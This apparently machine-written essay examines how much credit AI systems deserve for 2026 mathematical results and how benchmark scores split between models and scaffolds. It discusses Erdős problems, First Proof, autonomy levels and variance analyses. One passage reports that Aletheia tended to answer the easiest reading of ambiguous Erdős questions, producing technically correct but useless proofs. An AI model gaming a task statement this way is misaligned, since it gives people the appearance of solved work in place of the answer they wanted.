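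In December 2025, Google DeepMind tried all 700 problems that the site then listed as open, using Aletheia, an agent built around the Gemini Deep Think model. One part of Aletheia writes a proof, another checks it for flaws and a third revises it, until the checker approves the proof or the agent reaches a preset limit. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) say they ran the study because people tend to report only successes.

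Aletheia returned 212 answers as possibly correct and gave up on the other problems. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, spent about two weeks narrowing these down. Specialists then checked the remaining answers for correctness and novelty. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to mark, often because the question was open-ended, which left 200.

| Outcome | Number | Share of 700 problems | Share of 200 marked answers |
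|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct for the problem Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Apparently the first solution to all or part of a problem | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Apparently the first solution to a whole problem | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Any of these figures could truthfully be reported as the success rate. The shares of 200 show how reliable Aletheia's answers are when it gives one, and the shares of 700 show how much of a list of problems it can resolve. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects to treating even 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature rather than proved, and the 700 rely on the website's labels, which nobody had checked individually.

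The objection matters because nine of the 13 problems already had solutions. Aletheia found the published solutions to five of them and worked out solutions to the other four, for which people later discovered earlier solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) traces one of these, number 397, to an exam that China used in 2012 to pick its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had settled another, apparently without its authors noticing.

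Feng and colleagues conclude that many of the Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Their experts thought none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself. The Erdős list is therefore a very good choice for an agent that can search a vast literature and work through many obscure problems, but a poor test of mathematical depth.

Experts can neglect famous problems too. After an OpenAI model proved a long-standing conjecture in July 2026, Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects models to find easy solutions to other problems thought to be hard.

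People also did a lot of selecting after Aletheia had produced its answers. If Google DeepMind had posted all 200, readers would have found about 14 wrong or irrelevant answers for every useful one. Aletheia's checker had already filtered out 488 problems before the mathematicians' review, but it approved far too many bad proofs to replace the mathematicians.

The choice of which problems to rerun can also bias a comparison between systems. Feng and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Think, without the Aletheia software, the 13 problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. It solved eight, using about twice the computing per problem. Because the list contained only Aletheia's successes, Deep Think could at best match its score. Deep Think might have solved some of the other 687 problems, but the test did not include them.

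### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and this time it disclosed how many problems it had tried. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, which gives a success rate of about 9%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to the news site Retraction Watch.

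This result can't fairly be compared with either Aletheia's 0.6% or the 63 of 700 Erdős problems, which is also 9%, because the two studies counted different things. The first comparison would suggest a sixteenfold improvement in ten months, and the second would suggest no change.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 372 results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Partial progress can range from a slightly better bound to most of a proof. Two of Aletheia's four successes were also partial, but each fully answered one of several questions in its problem. Feng and colleagues had also removed every answer they could trace to earlier work. OpenAI published computer-checked versions of many of its proofs. Such checks catch errors better than human graders do, but they can't detect whether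 someone had already proved the theorem.

The lists of problems also differed. Google DeepMind tried every problem labeled open on one website. OpenAI compiled a much broader list, and adding easy problems to it would have raised the success rate, while adding famous ones would have lowered it. The list included some famous ones, since OpenAI reported advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Aletheia's best new solution, by contrast, was minor. The success rates therefore can't be used to measure how much the models improved, but the results leave little doubt that they improved a great deal. Measuring the improvement would require running the newer model on the same 700 problems, without access to anything published since December 2025, and having the same people grade the answers.

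Counting failed attempts also raises the estimate of how much computing each result took. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot plan. There were almost eleven attempts for each result, so if failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the total was about 32 hours per result.

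Little human labour is needed by comparison. If each prompt took six minutes to write, all 4,000 took 400 hours, or just over an hour per result. PUFF needed weeks of engineering for a single narrow task. That estimate of an hour excludes most of the work of formulating the problems, which mathematicians had done over many decades and published for anyone to use. It also excludes choosing the 4,000 problems and reading 722 manuscripts.

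### First Proof and questions with known answers

In First Proof, a February 2026 challenge, eleven mathematicians took ten questions from their own research, kept the answers unpublished, and gave AI systems a week to solve them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The mathematicians fixed the set of questions before any AI company saw it, so no company could leave its failures out of the count. Because the answers were unpublished, the models could not have seen them in training.

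OpenAI submitted an attempt at every question and believes that at least five have a high chance of being correct. It had also expected its attempt at the second question to be right, but withdrew that claim after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. Five out of ten would be 50%, far above the 9% that a later and presumably stronger model reached in October.

Most of this difference probably comes from the choice of questions. The mathematicians had already answered all ten, so known methods were enough to answer each one, whereas nobody knew whether that was true of the 4,000 open problems. The guides for choosing expert-system tasks used the same effect when they asked for test cases that an expert had already solved. Choosing solved questions was reasonable for First Proof because the organisers needed answers to mark against. The 50% is a fair estimate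 for a mathematician who needs a result that a capable colleague could prove, but it is far too optimistic for one working on a problem that nobody has been able to solve.

OpenAI's staff also helped during the week, and the company later added an appendix of example prompts meant to simulate its manual interactions with the models. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls the original effort a "chaotic sprint" with human prompting that broke the rules, and reports that OpenAI now believes a simple prompting strategy is enough for such challenges. The October release supports that belief. Rerunning the original ten questions would be weaker evidence because their answers are now public.

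First Proof tests a useful part of research, but not the choice of which question to ask. In every case, a mathematician had already extracted a precise question from a larger project.

### Levels of autonomy and significance

Feng and colleagues propose labelling AI-assisted results with a system modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Each result gets a letter for autonomy. H means people produced the core mathematics and the AI played a minor part, such as searching the literature. C means people and the AI both made essential contributions. A means the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

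A number then gives the mathematical significance, which only experts in the area can judge:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, suitable for a contest or a student exercise |
| 1 | A new result, but not enough for a research paper |
| 2 | Publishable in a respectable research journal |
| 3 | A major advance, at the level of the five leading general journals |
| 4 | A landmark, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

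Feng and colleagues grade a paper on eigenweights as A2. Eigenweights are constants in a formula that links geometry to number theory. Three mathematicians had calculated some eigenweights but didn't know how to find them all. One of the cases they had solved went into an internal benchmark, and a model solved it in a way the mathematicians preferred to their own. Google DeepMind then asked Aletheia for the general answer. A person asked about three families of cases, one at a time, and Aletheia solved each correctly, using methods from another branch of mathematics that the mathematicians did not know well.

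The A is accurate, because Aletheia produced all the mathematics in the solution. But Feng and colleagues define the human contribution as expository work "aside from posing the original questions", and posing those questions was the problem framing here. People discovered that eigenweights mattered, noticed that the general case was missing, and split it into three queries. The paper also grew out of a wider test of research problems on which the AI mostly made no progress, so people contributed by selecting this one afterwards.

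Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo's paper on gas molecules, which gets a C2, is about ways of placing molecules on a network so that no two are adjacent. Gemini Deep Think first proved an inequality that the two mathematicians wanted. They then asked Aletheia a harder question, with two types of molecule, and it gave them a proof outline containing the crucial ideas. Lee and Seo filled in the details and found simpler proofs for some steps. Usually people plan the proof and the AI carries it out, but here the roles were reversed.

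The second result's letter marks it as less autonomous than the first, but in both cases people posed the questions and the AI provided the main ideas. The letters differ only because Lee and Seo had to finish the proof. If a person spent ten years formulating a conjecture and a model proved it overnight, the result would get an A. A mathematician can therefore use the letters to tell who did the solving, but they hardly measure who did the framing.

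The levels also treat necessity differently from Epoch's labels. If a conversation with an AI leads someone to the key idea but the AI makes no mathematical contribution, Feng and colleagues grade the result H, even if the research would not have happened otherwise. Epoch asks whether people would probably have failed without the AI, which is what an ablation tests. The same theorem could therefore be "primarily human" under Feng and colleagues' levels and "human + AI" under Epoch's labels.

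For some results, Feng and colleagues also publish a short card listing who asked for what and who supplied which step, which is more informative than the letters. The card for an extension of Erdős problem 1051 shows that people asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization" and Gemini Deep Think proposed one, which people then generalized further and proved. The model therefore did a small part of the problem formulation, which would not be clear from the letter C alone.

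### What "no human input" covered

The best-known claim of autonomy from 2026 concerns 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on a set of on-off switches, with three switches in each condition, and the task is to find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies them all. With n switches, trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c above zero.

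In October 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis by finding algorithms that solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. In the provenance statement for *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

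The phrase covers the work from when Claude received the task to when it had the algorithm. That is the hardest part, and Claude clearly deserves an A for autonomy. But it didn't have to discover that 3-SAT was worth attacking. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999, and by Anthropic's count more than 800 papers assume it or something stronger, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Unlike most problems in computer science, the hypothesis already had a precise statement, a literature and a clear test of success.

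Anthropic does not say in its provenance statement who chose the problem or what the prompt was. OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day. This coincidence is easier to explain if both companies were giving their models famous open problems than if each model picked this one independently.

How much credit Claude deserves could depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Hundreds of papers had assumed that no such algorithm existed, so deciding to look for one was an important step. Claude made that decision if it was asked to prove or refute the hypothesis, but a person made it if Claude was asked for a faster algorithm. In the second case, the hint would be as short as "colour the squares" in the checkerboard puzzle. Publishing the prompt would show who made the decision.

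After the discovery, a team spent ten days rewriting OpenAI's first version of its own proof, which was "completely unreadable", according to Novaknown, citing *Science*. The rewriting affects who can understand the result but doesn't change who discovered it.

Other accounts from 2026 describe human input that had no mathematical content but may still have mattered. Anthropic reports that when Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, the person working with it mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". These seem to have helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt behind the July proof was meant to make the model put in enough effort.

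In Anthropic's work on breaking ciphers, the person also kept the model on the chosen target. Willison (2026) quotes prompts that include "no we don't want to change the targets" and a demand for something worth publishing. The model worked for 60 hours, but on its own it might have switched to an easier target or stopped.

Encouragement contributes almost no information by the measure Xie and colleagues use, and a count of interventions would exaggerate its contribution. An ablation would be more useful and cheap to run. It would give the model the same problem with and without the encouragement and count the solutions. If the model gives up without the messages, people are still supplying a judgment about which problems are worth persisting with. A standard line in the prompt could probably supply most of that judgment, so models are unlikely to need this kind of help from people for long.

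### From formal language to ordinary words

Stating the problem used to take far more expertise. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. But people first translated the problems by hand into formal mathematical language, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof worked in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The systems solved one problem in minutes and took up to three days on others, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

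Translating a problem into Lean takes judgment. The translator has to choose a definition for every object, make every hidden assumption explicit and decide what counts as an answer. The resulting statement has only one meaning, and the program gets a definite signal when it has succeeded.

At the 2025 Olympiad, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. Each solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal score. People no longer had to translate the problems by hand, and the results were better than a year earlier. The improvement can't be attributed to the change of language, because the models were different too.

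Olympiad problems, however, are unusually clearly worded, because a committee revises them until hundreds of teenagers can understand them in the same way. The Erdős problems are worded less carefully, and they show what can go wrong without a formal statement. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a problem other than the one Erdős meant, and many of these were trivial. Feng and colleagues found that when a question was ambiguous, the model tended to choose the interpretation that was easiest to answer, even if an expert would immediately see that it was wrong.

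Nearly four out of five correct proofs were therefore useless because of how the problem was stated. The people who wrote the statements are partly to blame. Sawhney and Sellke, for example, corrected a misprint in one of the Erdős problems while working through them with GPT-5. But experts usually fix a badly worded question without noticing, and in December 2025 Aletheia often didn't fix it.

Models have since taken over much of the translation. For its ten results in August, OpenAI had the same model write a Lean version of each argument afterwards. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude translated the theorem's proof into Lean in 11 days, proving 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. Mathematicians had expected this to take years.

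This leaves people with the small but important job of checking that the theorem in the Lean file is the one claimed in the paper, since Lean can only confirm that the proof establishes the theorem as written in the file. For the 3-SAT result, Anthropic kept the file containing the formal statement short so that a person could read it. OpenAI's Lean file proves the result for a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper, though either algorithm refutes the hypothesis. In 2024, people had to write the formal statement, and now they mostly have to read it, which takes much less time but still requires knowing what the problem was meant to be.

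### Changing only the instructions

Outside mathematics, people can rarely give a model a famous question in one sentence. They have to explain what they want, and several experiments have measured how much the explanation matters.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to different OpenAI image generators and asked them to reproduce a target image in ten tries. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with the older DALL-E 2. They also wrote different prompts, after learning by trial and error what the better model could do.

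To separate the two effects, the researchers ran the older group's prompts through the newer model. The total improvement then splits into two steps:

total gain = (new model with old prompts − old model with old prompts) + (new model with new prompts − new model with old prompts)

The first bracket accounted for 51% of the gain and the second for 49%, so about half the apparent improvement in the model came from people learning to use it. Because the two parts interact, changing the prompts first could have given a different split, but it would still be a mistake to credit the whole gain to the model.

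A third group used DALL-E 3 while a language model silently rewrote their prompts. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. The language model had taken over part of the framing and made the results worse, probably because it added details the user had not asked for. These image generators are old, and a current model would surely rewrite prompts better, but it would still have to find out what the user wanted.

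OpenAI's GDPval (2025) measures performance at office work, using tasks that experienced professionals based on their own jobs. In one experiment, the researchers cut the long, detailed instructions to 42% of their original length by removing context such as where to look in the attached files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A human employee might have known it from previous assignments or asked a colleague.

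Adding instructions had the opposite effect. GPT-5 could already look at images of its own documents, but it did so in only 15% of runs. After the researchers told it to check its files carefully before submitting them, and made some changes to the scaffold, that share rose to 97% and its win rate against human professionals rose by 5 percentage points.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear scoring, a changing environment or a need to seek out information. Among tasks that take people equally long, each extra point of messiness went with an AI success rate about 8 percentage points lower. The researchers compared different tasks rather than varying the messiness of the same task, so the messier tasks may have been harder in other ways. The tasks were also fairly tidy, with an average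 score of about 3 out of 16 and none above 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

Progress was about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the other half. So agents were getting better at messy work, but there was no clear sign that messiness lowered their performance less than before.

More recently, researchers have tested whether agents can get the missing information themselves. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) replaced the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified with vague summaries. An agent either worked from the summary alone or could also question a simulated user who had the full report. Asking questions raised performance by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone. But agents tended not to ask unless the instructions encouraged it, and they had trouble telling a vague request from a complete one.

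Gloaguen and colleagues found much the same pattern with bugs that no longer existed. Adding one sentence about abstaining made GPT-5.4 mini far more likely to leave the code alone. In both experiments, the agents already had much of the ability they needed, but people supplied the suspicion that something was wrong with the request.

The gap has therefore narrowed much more for some kinds of task statement than for others. Models no longer need a person to restate a well-defined mathematical problem for them, and in October 2026 a single prompt was usually enough. There is much less evidence that they can do without context that nobody has written down. Greater intelligence can help an agent notice that something is missing, but to learn which of two reasonable formats a client prefers, the agent still has to ask or see the client's earlier work.

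To track how much models depend on human framing, researchers could give each new model the same requests in full and shortened form, with and without the chance to ask questions. The tasks would need to be difficult even in full. Once models solve nearly all the full versions, the gap between full and shortened scores can only shrink as later models improve on the shortened ones, so an easy test would make the missing context look less important than it is.

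## Scaffolds: separating the model from the software around it

After people state a task, a scaffold presents it to the model and carries out the actions the model outputs. An agent's benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. In 2026 several teams tried to estimate how much of the difference between scores comes from each. Taken at face value, their estimates of the scaffold's share range from 0.3% of the difference to most of it.

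### What a scaffold does in one run

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, gave agents hospital jobs such as resolving an insurance denial, which means moving between a patient's records, the insurer's website and a fax portal. The scaffold begins by building the context, which is everything the model will see: the instructions, descriptions of the tools, and some or all of the history so far. The model replies with an action, such as opening the patient's record. The scaffold carries out the action, collects the result and updates the stored state of the run, which can include a plan or a summary of earlier steps. Then it either stops, for example because time has run out, or builds a new context and repeats the cycle. In symbols, each cycle is

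context = C(state)

action = model(context)

result and new state = U(state, action)

and a third procedure, T(state), decides when to stop. The scaffold consists of C, U and T. The model remembers nothing from one step to the next except what C puts in front of it.

Small choices in these procedures can have large effects. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues hid the tools behind a search function, so the model had to look up a tool and then run it through a second command. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, found the tools but tried to call them directly by name, and the scaffold rejected such calls in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations. The model recovered and scored the same but used three times as many tokens. In another experiment, the researchers removed the feature that keeps a written plan in view. On browser jobs, GPT-OSS-120B then stopped after a median of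 63 turns instead of 176.5, and its score fell from 0.18 to about zero. Qwen's score on the same jobs didn't change.

### A statistical model of the score

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from a record of who answered what. Here the agents are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions:

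log-odds of solving a task = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

If p is the chance of success, the log-odds are ln[p / (1 − p)], which is zero when the chance is 50%. Suppose the model effect is 1.0, the scaffold effect 0.5, the pair effect −0.2 and the difficulty 0.3. The log-odds are then 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.0, which is a 73% chance of success. If the scaffold effect were zero, the chance would be 62%. The pair effect is whatever the separate model and scaffold effects leave unexplained. It includes how well the scaffold suits a particular family of models, as well as luck and unrecorded differences between versions of a scaffold.

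Bulut assumes that the effects of each kind follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and estimates the variance of each distribution. The scaffold's share is then

scaffold variance / (model variance + scaffold variance + pair variance)

Task difficulty is not in the denominator, so the shares describe differences between agents, not between individual results.

Bulut applied this to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, submitted between October 2023 and September 2026. The model accounts for 53% of the variance, the scaffold for 38% and the pair for 9%. He warns against trusting this split, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran with only one model. Suppose a company submits its own model in its own scaffold, nobody else uses either, and the agent's ability is 2 log-odds units above average. The data can't show whether the model or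 the scaffold is responsible. The method still divides the 2 units in proportion to the estimated variances, assigning about 1.06 to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair. This division comes from the assumed distributions and is not evidence of how good the company's scaffold is.

To get a better estimate, Bulut removed runs until every remaining model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every remaining scaffold had at least two models. This left 35 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds. The shares became 81% for the model (95% interval 54 to 93%), 14% for the scaffold (2 to 39%) and 5% for the pair (2 to 14%). The intervals are wide because there is so little data, and the one for the scaffold just includes the 38% from the full leaderboard.

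The scaffold's share fell partly because of better separation, but also because the model variance tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11. The scaffold variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share among the 35 runs would have been about 30%.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done in a command-line terminal, gives much better evidence. Over half of its 55 models ran in more than one scaffold, most runs include five attempts at each task, and the benchmark's creators ran many of the models in a reference scaffold called Terminus 2. Across 143 runs, the model accounts for 88% of the variance (interval 82 to 93%), the scaffold for 8% (4 to 14%) and the particular pairing of the two for 4% (2 to 6%). These intervals are also narrower. As a check, Bulut re-estimated the model effects without the Terminus 2 runs, compared them with 25 models' scores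 in Terminus 2, and found a correlation of 0.95.

These methods are sensitive to bad data. Two of the SWE-bench result files wrongly marked all or most tasks as unsolved. If Bulut had left them in, the pair variance would have been more than five times as large.

### Large gaps for the same model

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and concluded that scaffolds matter a great deal. They measured the gap between the best and worst scores of every model that appeared in at least two scaffolds. The median gap was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, ranged from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds. By comparison, the top thirty entries on the leaderboard are all within 8.8 points of one another.

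Some of that gap is not due to the choice of scaffold. When a team submitted the same model and scaffold more than once, the scores differed by a median of 5.4 points. The company EPAM submitted its scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and solved 198, 277 and then 314 of the 500 tasks. The scores presumably rose because EPAM kept improving the software. The gap between best and worst also grows with the number of scaffolds. If scores follow a normal distribution, nine of them span about three standard deviations on average, while two span about 1.1. A popular model, which is tested with more scaffolds, will therefore tend to show a larger gap than an obscure one, even if scaffolds affect both equally.

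*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects more gaps of this kind. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the 4.9 points separating the six leading models in the standard scaffold. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, which people designed for repairing software, and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two scaffolds. These cases show that the scaffold can have a very large effect, but they are a poor guide to its usual effect. People are much more likely to publicise a new scaffold that raised a score by ten points than one that made no difference, so the collection doesn't show how many scaffolds were tried, just as a list of solved mathematics problems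 doesn't show how many were attempted.

The same paper also reports a controlled experiment on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs for each combination:

| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal scaffold doesn't retry failed tool calls or compress the history. The improved one does both, and the full one also checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are about equally capable. They also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but three of those reversals depend on a gap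 of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

A test on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, is weaker evidence. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. GPT-4o's score varied most, from 0.400 in one scaffold to 0.667 in another, but that is a difference of only four tasks out of 15. When the researchers reran one combination of model and scaffold unchanged, its score moved by two tasks. None of the gaps between a model's best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant. However, all three models did worst in the same scaffold, which suggests that at least part of the effect is real.

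### Different denominators and different ranges

At the other extreme, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

Most of the apparent contradiction with the other studies comes from the denominator. Dan and colleagues divide by all the variation in individual results, including the 32% associated with the task and the 65% that varies from run to run. Bulut divides only by the variation between agents. The unrounded figures from Dan and colleagues are 2.65% for the model, 0.29% for the scaffold and 0.36% for their interaction, or 3.3% in total. The model accounts for 80% of that total, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction for 11%, which is close to Bulut's result.

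Wang and colleagues ran all 25 combinations of five models and five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Wang and colleagues call the scaffold and interaction together the "harness share", which is about a quarter here. But the interaction belongs equally to the model, so a "model share" calculated the same way would be 70%, and the two shares would overlap because both include the interaction.

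The table makes all of these results roughly comparable. The last three rows leave out variation between tasks and, where the study measured it, between repeated runs.

| Agents compared | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
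| SWE-Bench Pro V2, three models in three scaffolds | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Medical tasks, five models in five scaffolds | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified, three similar models in three very different scaffolds | 3% | 88% | 9% |

Bulut's shares are in log-odds and the others are in scores or results, so small differences between the rows mean little. The last row differs more because Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and built three scaffolds to be far apart. As a result, average scores differ by less than two points between the models and by ten between the scaffolds. The SWE-bench leaderboard has almost the opposite mix, because its models span nearly three years of progress and teams built most of its scaffolds to compete.

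Wang and colleagues saw the same effect within one study. On questions about long patient histories, changing the model made more difference than changing the scaffold when they compared all five models. When they left out two of the models and kept the same scaffolds, changing the scaffold made more difference.

Scaffolds can also have a large effect while accounting for a small share of the variance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scaffold accounts for only 8% of the variance, but its standard deviation is 0.47 log-odds units. For a task that an agent would otherwise solve half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average raises the chance to almost 62%. A model one standard deviation better raises it to about 82%. Two scaffolds can therefore differ by ten points even when the scaffold's share of the variance is under 10%.

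Newer models may be less sensitive to the choice between good scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified depending on the scaffold, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. This is suggestive at best, because the second range mixes two models and covers just three scaffolds. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, changing the scaffold shifted GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and that of Inkling, the weakest of the three, by 7.5. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could not have raised their scores much. The choice could still affect cost, since Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another. An unsuitable scaffold can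 also still hurt a newer model. GPT-5 lost 34 points when people put it in a scaffold that wasn't built for software repair.

Even a modest scaffold effect makes it harder to rank models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the reliability of rankings from nine agent benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models, because each benchmark had tried only two or three scaffolds. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by 0.10 at most. The researchers also found that changing the scaffold often changes which tasks an agent solves without changing its total much, an effect that average scores don't show.

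### Whether the effects simply add

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use a statistical model like Bulut's but without the pair effect, so they assume that a scaffold helps every model by the same amount in log-odds. This lets them combine leaderboards that have few agents in common and predict how a model will do in a scaffold nobody has tried it with. But when Liu and colleagues tested whether one scaffold's advantage over another stays the same when the model changes, they found that it changed significantly in six of nine cases.

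Part of this disagreement comes from the units. A scaffold that adds 1 to the log-odds of success raises a weaker agent's chance from 50% to 73%, but a stronger agent's from 90% to only 96%. The effect is the same for both agents in log-odds, but almost four times as large for the weaker one in percentage points. Ge and colleagues work in log-odds. Liu and colleagues count solved tasks, so their study could find interactions even if the additive model were exactly right.

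Bulut predicted scores more accurately when he added model and scaffold effects in log-odds instead of percentage points. He tested this on 36 held-out runs whose model and scaffold both appeared in other runs, but never together. Adding the average scores of the model and the scaffold in percentage points gave predictions that missed the true score by 13.7 points on average, compared with 7.4 points when he added the effects in log-odds.

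A change of units can't explain why the better scaffold for one model is the worse one for another. In Bulut's smaller sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best average result, 53%, with EPAM's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that scaffold, compared with 38 to 39% with two others, Agentless and AutoCodeRover. Liu and colleagues report the same two reversals. This is evidence against a purely additive model, but EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by up to 23 points, so some of the reversal may come from comparing different versions of EPAM's software.

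Bulut rejects the additive model, in which AI model and scaffold effects simply add together, on both benchmarks. But the effects specific to each model-scaffold pair are fairly small, with a standard deviation of 0.54 on SWE-bench Verified compared with 1.29 for the AI models, so an additive model is good enough for rough predictions. Accurate predictions are weak evidence that scaffold effects have been measured properly, because predictions that ignore the scaffold can be about as accurate. For the 36 hidden runs, using the AI model's average score in its other scaffolds missed by 7.2 points, slightly less than the full statistical model did. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, knowing the scaffold reduced the average error only from 4.9 points to 4.1.

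Liu and colleagues also fitted an additive model to the scores of 20 combinations of ten scaffolds and seven models, and it explained 98.9% of the variance. This is weak support for Ge and colleagues, because the fit uses 16 free parameters to describe 20 scores and would look good on almost any data.

### Taking the scaffold's work away

These shares don't measure what an agent could do without a scaffold, because every agent in the comparison has one. Removing parts of the scaffold is more informative. Wang and colleagues limited the context to about 65,000 tokens and then switched off the feature that summarises older history. On browser jobs, Qwen's score fell from 0.44 to 0.05, because the history overflowed in 67 of 72 runs. They had set the limit low so that the feature would matter. With their normal limits, the commercial and open-source scaffolds they tested summarised history in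 only 2 to 5% of runs.

ComtradeBench shows how much of a task a scaffold can take over. Agents have to download trade records from an unreliable source, and the benchmark's original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no AI model scored 96.8. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then had the models do the scaffold's work themselves. On one task with duplicate records, all seven models had produced identical, correct answers in the original scaffold. Without its help, GPT-5 and three Claude models still got everything right, but accuracy fell to 0.4 for GPT-4o and to zero for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

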